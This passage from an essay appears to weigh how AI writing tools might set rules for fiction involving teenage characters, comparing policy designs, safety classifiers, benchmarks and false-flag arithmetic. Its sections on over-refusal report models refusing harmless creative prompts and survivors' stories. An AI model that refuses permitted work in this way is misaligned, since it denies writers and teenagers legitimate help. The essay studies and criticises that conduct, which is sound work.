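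The rule depends entirely on the word "sexual", and whoever labels the training examples decides what that word means. Models' descriptions of their own safety policies also differ. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek described the same kind of rule in only 31% of categories. Models' scores for consistency with their own stated rules ranged from 0.245 to 0.800. A developer who leaves a subject to the model's judgement may therefore get a different rule with each new model.

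The third design keeps the prohibition fixed and adds guidance. A draft could be as short as this:

1. Treat a character as a minor if the text states or implies an age under 18, or presents the character as a child whatever age it states.
2. Never write explicit sexual detail about a minor or present a minor to the reader as an object of sexual interest. The character's consent, the period, the local law and the user's purpose make no difference.
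3. Never act as the romantic partner of a user under 18, play a minor in a romance with any user, or present an adult's romantic pursuit of a minor as desirable.
4. Within these limits, write about adolescence as readily as any other part of life. Crushes, dating, break-ups, jealousy, changing bodies and the aftermath of abuse are ordinary subjects.
5. Use what safeguarding professionals know about pressure, power and secrecy to portray relationships truthfully. A harmful relationship is not in itself a reason to refuse a story.
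6. If a user seems to be describing her own life, respond to her before continuing any fiction.

The order matters. Nothing in the last three points is an exception to the first three, and the rule should state this.

Meta has already written a rule of this kind. According to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), the guidelines that replaced Meta's withdrawn standard allow a romantic story for a minor if it is "non-sexual and non-sensual" and neither the user nor the AI is a character in it. They also define "discuss", which most policies leave undefined, as "providing information without visualization".

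The third design's main weakness is its length. Each added sentence is another chance to misread the rule, and a list of ordinary subjects is never complete. A labeller who treats the list as exhaustive might reject a story about a sleepover because sleepovers aren't on it. Labellers would also still have to make the hardest judgements, such as how long a teenage narrator may dwell on the looks of somebody he likes.

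### Five requests

The table gives the likely outcome when a user makes each of five requests under each design.

| Request | Copied grades | Single prohibition | Prohibition with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first crush | Written | Usually written, unless a labeller has taught the model that crushes are sexual | Written |
| A boy embarrassed by his breaking voice | Unclear, as there is no behaviour to grade | Usually written, unless the model treats puberty as sexual content | Written |
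| The aftermath of abuse in a survivor's story | Refused | Could go either way | Written, without sexual detail |
| Sexual detail about a same-age teenage couple | Permitted if a professional would grade the relationship green | Refused | Refused |
| A romance between secondary school pupils whose ages the user hasn't given | Unclear, as the grade depends on their ages | Usually written, but the model has to guess whether the limits apply | Written, with both characters treated as minors |

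The model must refuse the fourth request under any acceptable rule, so that row alone is enough to reject copying the grades. Adding a prohibition on sexual content that applies before the grades would fix that row, but the model would still refuse the survivor's story.

The single prohibition does much better. It gets the most dangerous request right, and a sensible model would probably write the other four stories most of the time. But a novelist who needs the same kind of scene thirty times will probably be refused some of the time, and she can't tell from the rule whether a refusal was a mistake.

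The fifth request is the most instructive because nothing about it is alarming and the user may never have thought about the characters' ages. Under the third design, the model doesn't need to ask how old they are, because it treats school pupils as minors and applies the limits to the romance from the start.

### Policies written as prompts

Developers have traditionally trained classifiers on thousands of texts labeled by people, without giving the classifier the rule behind the labels. If the developer changes the rule, someone has to relabel the texts and retrain the classifier.

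The alternative is to give a reasoning model both the written policy and the text to check, and ask it for a label. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that OpenAI released for this purpose. Anyone can download them, and they output their reasoning along with the label. A developer can add a sentence about puberty to the policy in the prompt and see the effect the same day.

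According to OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, each of the six teen safety policies the company released in March 2026 is a separate text containing labels and examples, and comes with its own test cases. The developer passes the policy and the content to the model, then decides what each label should trigger, such as blocking the text or sending it to a person for review. OpenAI recommends rerunning the test cases after any edit to the policy and before using the new version.

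OpenAI says that even experienced teams writing such policies "often struggle to translate high-level safety goals into precise, operational rules", because the job requires knowledge of both the subject and AI. The pack contains a small example of this problem. The announcement calls one category "Romantic or violent roleplay", but the pack's own description calls it "Dangerous or inappropriate roleplay". A developer reading the first name would expect the category to include any romantic roleplay with a teenager. The second name leaves open whether chaste romantic roleplay counts, so the policy's wording has to settle it.

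The pack is also designed to protect teenage users, so a developer shouldn't expect it to cover teenage characters in an adult's novel. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, encourages developers to adapt them, and says they don't reflect all of its internal policies. A developer could add a seventh policy for characters, and the six-point draft would need little more than examples to serve as its prompt. The examples could describe requests in general terms, as the table above does, so nobody would have to write a prohibited scene.

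The developer would also have to choose the labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a middle label, "Controversial", for text that people might reasonably classify differently depending on context or policy. This label would suit a passage in which the narrator lingers a little too long on a classmate's appearance. Text with this label should get a slower check before anyone sees it. If it went straight to users, the developer would be permitting a degree of sexualisation, as Meta's old standard did.

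### How consistently models apply a policy

OpenAI tested its safeguard models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model succeeded in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%. This is a strict test. For example, a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right in only 47% of cases (0.86⁵). OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. A developer may therefore want to use policy prompts while the rule is changing and train a dedicated classifier once it has settled.

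The most useful study for choosing between the designs is *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026). They labelled 4,000 posts from the social media platform Bluesky under its own moderation policy, then gave several models different amounts of that policy. Models that received only the names and short definitions of the prohibited categories flagged far more posts than the human labellers had. Detailed rules on what counted and what didn't roughly halved the flagging and made the decisions more accurate.

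Bare category definitions are close to the single prohibition, and the detailed rules are close to the third design. Contrary to what one might expect, the longer policy in this study did not give the models more reasons to object, because most of the added detail described what to leave alone. Fiction may turn out differently, and Bluesky's categories include threats and self-harm as well as sexual content.

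Majumdar and colleagues also asked two of the models to quote the parts of the policy they had relied on. When both chose the same label, they tended to quote the same rules. When one called a post rude and the other called it safe, the first more often quoted the definition of rudeness and the second more often quoted the list of exceptions. A policy on teenage characters could avoid some of these disagreements by defining sexual content so that it doesn't include a breaking voice, instead of listing a breaking voice as an exception. There is a limit to how much text is worth adding, though, since one of the models never quoted about half of Bluesky's 177 rules.

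Specialised safety classifiers did worse than general models. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, flagged 15% of a set of posts from news organisations, universities and similar bodies, though human labellers had found nothing unsafe in them. Giving it Bluesky's policy reduced this to about 4%, but it still performed worse than the general model it was built from. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in image classifiers, which often detected risky content but didn't reliably follow a policy when the rules changed. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms may therefore keep flagging mentions of puberty even when the developer's policy allows them.

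### What child safety benchmarks reward

Several recent benchmarks test how models deal with children, and their results vary widely. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 500 prompts in which a child was at risk, either as the user or as someone else's target. Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of them and GPT-5.4 failed 58%, though the newer GPT-5.5 did considerably better. Average results were worse on KORA, another benchmark. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that a typical model failed nearly half of KORA's scenarios.

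A developer could easily misuse these scores when judging a rule on fiction. A model should decline or redirect every CAREBench prompt, so a program that answered everything with the same one-line refusal would pass 99.9% of the time, but it would also refuse all the stories in the table. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues say that they don't measure over-refusal and that developers should use the benchmark alongside tests that do.

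The treatment of fiction also calls for care. CAREBench's automated judges give no credit for a fictional setting if the reply would still help someone harm a child, which is right for a grooming script. But KORA's list of risks includes "depictions" of sexual violence "regardless of fictional framing". Read literally, that covers a novel in which a survivor tells the police what happened, even without any sexual detail. KORA does penalise one kind of excessive caution, which is treating an older child like a much younger one.

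In KORA's tests, every model improved when the testers stated the child's age, by 26 points on average. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) found that, for questions from children aged seven to 11, hints that a child was asking raised models' scores, and stating the age raised them further. Both studies concern the user's age. It would be sensible to test whether a model also handles fiction better if it first works out the characters' ages, and whether it keeps those ages separate from the user's.

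Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) found in *MinorBench* that six models' compliance with child safety rules varied substantially with the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Testing a model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how well a homework app or writing tool built on it will follow those rules.

### What is known about over-refusal

Direct evidence on stories about teenagers is scarce, but related evidence is worrying. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, describes several refusals of harmless creative prompts. Claude Fable 5 rejected four of them as prohibited "cyber content", even on repeated attempts. An image model refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. A filter that confuses a subject with a danger could also refuse a harmless scene set in a school changing room.

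*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that outside developers can use, flagged content about age and generations more often than any other category except politically sensitive topics in China. Within that category, content about teenagers and youth stood out. The endpoint also flagged many descriptions of police dramas for violence. The count doesn't show how many of the flags on teenage subjects were mistaken. The flags on police dramas are a stronger sign of a problem, because a description of a television programme is not an act of violence.

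In *CR4T*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 513 prompts, mostly taken from MinorBench and a similar benchmark for children and adolescents. Of the 2,052 replies, 237 were refusals and only 25 were unsafe. Many of the refusals were probably correct, since the benchmarks test whether models will decline. An and colleagues still count a bare refusal to a teenager as a failure, because it ends the conversation with someone who may need help.

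Their remedy was to have a model rewrite unsafe replies and refusals as guidance suited to the user's age. This cut refusals by about two-thirds and unsafe replies from 25 to eight. Rewriting every reply, including the good ones, worked less well and made two of the four models refuse more often than before. The technique would suit the survivor's story, where the model could replace a mistaken refusal with a chapter without sexual detail. It should not be used on requests for sexual content about minors, which the model must refuse.

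### Why most flags would be wrong

When violations are rare enough, even an accurate classifier flags more harmless requests than violations. Suppose users send 100,000 requests for stories about teenagers, 500 of which violate the prohibition, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the violations and 95% of the harmless requests. It catches 475 violations and misses 25. It also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 harmless requests, so about 91% of its 5,450 flags are wrong.

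These numbers are invented, but Majumdar and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Only 2.7% of the randomly chosen posts in their study were unsafe. Among the four models they tested most closely, between 31% and 55% of flags on the random posts were right. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, most of which were unsafe, the same models were right about 87% or 88% of the time. A developer who tested a classifier only on suspicious material would badly overestimate how well it works on ordinary requests.

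To reduce the wrong flags, the developer has to improve the classifier's accuracy on harmless requests. In the next table, only that accuracy changes, and the number of correct flags stays at 475.

| Harmless requests labelled correctly | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,975 | 91% |
| 99% | 995 | 68% |
| 99.9% | About 100 | 17% |

A second check also helps. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out content in areas such as self-harm, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. If a second classifier in the example were also right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 451 correct flags and 249 wrong ones would remain. The share of wrong flags would fall from 91% to 36%, but the system would miss another 24 violations. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a phrase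 that misleads one classifier will often mislead the other.

GPT-5.6 also wrongly flags acceptable posts more often when they resemble moderated ones. The rates that Majumdar and colleagues report imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the acceptable posts in the random sample, about 18% of those in a sample chosen for resembling moderated posts, and roughly three-quarters of the posts that Bluesky had flagged by mistake. Stories about first relationships and surviving abuse share much of their vocabulary with prohibited content, so they would probably be wrongly flagged far more often than average.

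Even at an average rate of 5%, wrong flags add up over a book. A novelist who asks for help with 40 harmless scenes has an 87% chance of getting at least one if the errors are independent.

### Why the two errors are not equal

Producing sexual content about a minor is a much worse error than wrongly refusing a legitimate scene. The content may be illegal, the user can copy it, and the developer can't take it back. A writer who is wrongly refused can complain, try another tool or write the scene herself. A developer should therefore accept some wrong refusals close to the boundary in order to have fewer violations.

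With these invented numbers, the classifier interrupts about ten harmless requests for each violation it stops. If an interruption means a few seconds' delay while a second check runs, almost anyone would accept that trade-off. If each flag closed an account and sent a report to the authorities, 4,975 innocent people would be accused of seeking sexual material about children. The harm from a wrong flag depends mostly on what the developer does next, so the more serious steps should wait for stronger evidence than a single flag.

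The trade-off between blocking harmless writing and allowing harmful writing exists only in borderline cases. Refusing to write about a boy's breaking voice blocks harmless writing without protecting any child. Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while a clearer definition can reduce both.

There is little direct research on how mistaken refusals harm writers, but some of the likely harms are easy to see. A 15-year-old who asks for help with a story about her first crush, and is told the subject is forbidden, may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the crush. A refusal can hurt a survivor of abuse more. If she has finally decided to write about what was done to her and gets a notice about prohibited content, she has received the response that many abused children fear from adults, and she can't be expected to dismiss it as an occasional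 error.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) argues that in conversations about mental health, a refusal score doesn't show whether the model gave support suited to the user's age. Its test keeps each scenario the same and varies how openly a simulated teenager talks and how she responds to a refusal or a suggestion of help outside the chat. A developer could use the same method on fiction to see what happens after a refusal. A model that explains the limit in one sentence and offers to continue the story does much less damage than one that ends the conversation, even though most tests count both as refusals.

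### Testing a draft before using it

Before a developer trains a model on draft rules, people with different expertise should try to apply them. Safeguarding professionals can judge whether the guidance on pressure and power is sound. Novelists will notice when a rule would prohibit an ordinary novel, and lawyers know which texts could cause legal problems in which countries. Each person should label the same cases independently before the group discusses them.

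This rule can be tested entirely with non-sexual cases, so nobody needs to write or read sexual content about minors. In some places, creating such content could be a crime even if it was only for a test. The test set can still include requests the model should decline, such as an adult asking it to play a 15-year-old on a chaste date or to tell a teacher's courtship of a pupil as a sweet romance. Without such requests, almost all the cases would be acceptable stories, which would make measures such as kappa hard to interpret.

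Some cases should come in pairs that differ in one fact. A crush between two boys should get the same label as one between a boy and a girl. A story about two friends at a school dance should get a different label if the user plays one of the friends and asks the model to play the other. If the labels change or stay the same when they shouldn't, the developer knows which fact people are misreading.

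Labellers should also record which sentence of the rule decided each case, because matching labels can hide unclear wording. Two people may both reject a story, one because she thinks a character is being sexualised and the other because he has misread the sentence about adults. When labels differ, the recorded sentences show which wording needs work.

A larger test measures agreement more precisely. If two people agree on 80% of 50 cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 200 cases, it is about six. The developer should publish the agreement within each profession, between professions and for each subject, because people could agree well overall and still split completely over abuse. Some disagreement is normal. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had a second parent re-label part of CAREBench, the two parents agreed on 78% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.525.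 If agreement on plain stories about crushes were well below that, the draft wouldn't be ready.

The panel can also test whether the full draft works better than the single prohibition. Half of the labellers in each profession could receive only the prohibition and the other half the full draft. If the labellers with the full draft don't agree more often, or if they start to approve requests that the prohibition excludes, the developer should cut or rewrite the extra sentences.

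Once the wording proves reliable, the developer can run the model and the classifier several times each on the same cases and compare their decisions with the panel's. It should report wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, because a single accuracy figure wouldn't distinguish them. It should also keep some cases private, as CAREBench does, so that a later model can't score well by having seen the answers. The developer should rerun the private cases after every edit to the rule, since a change meant to allow the survivor's story could also allow content the rule should block.
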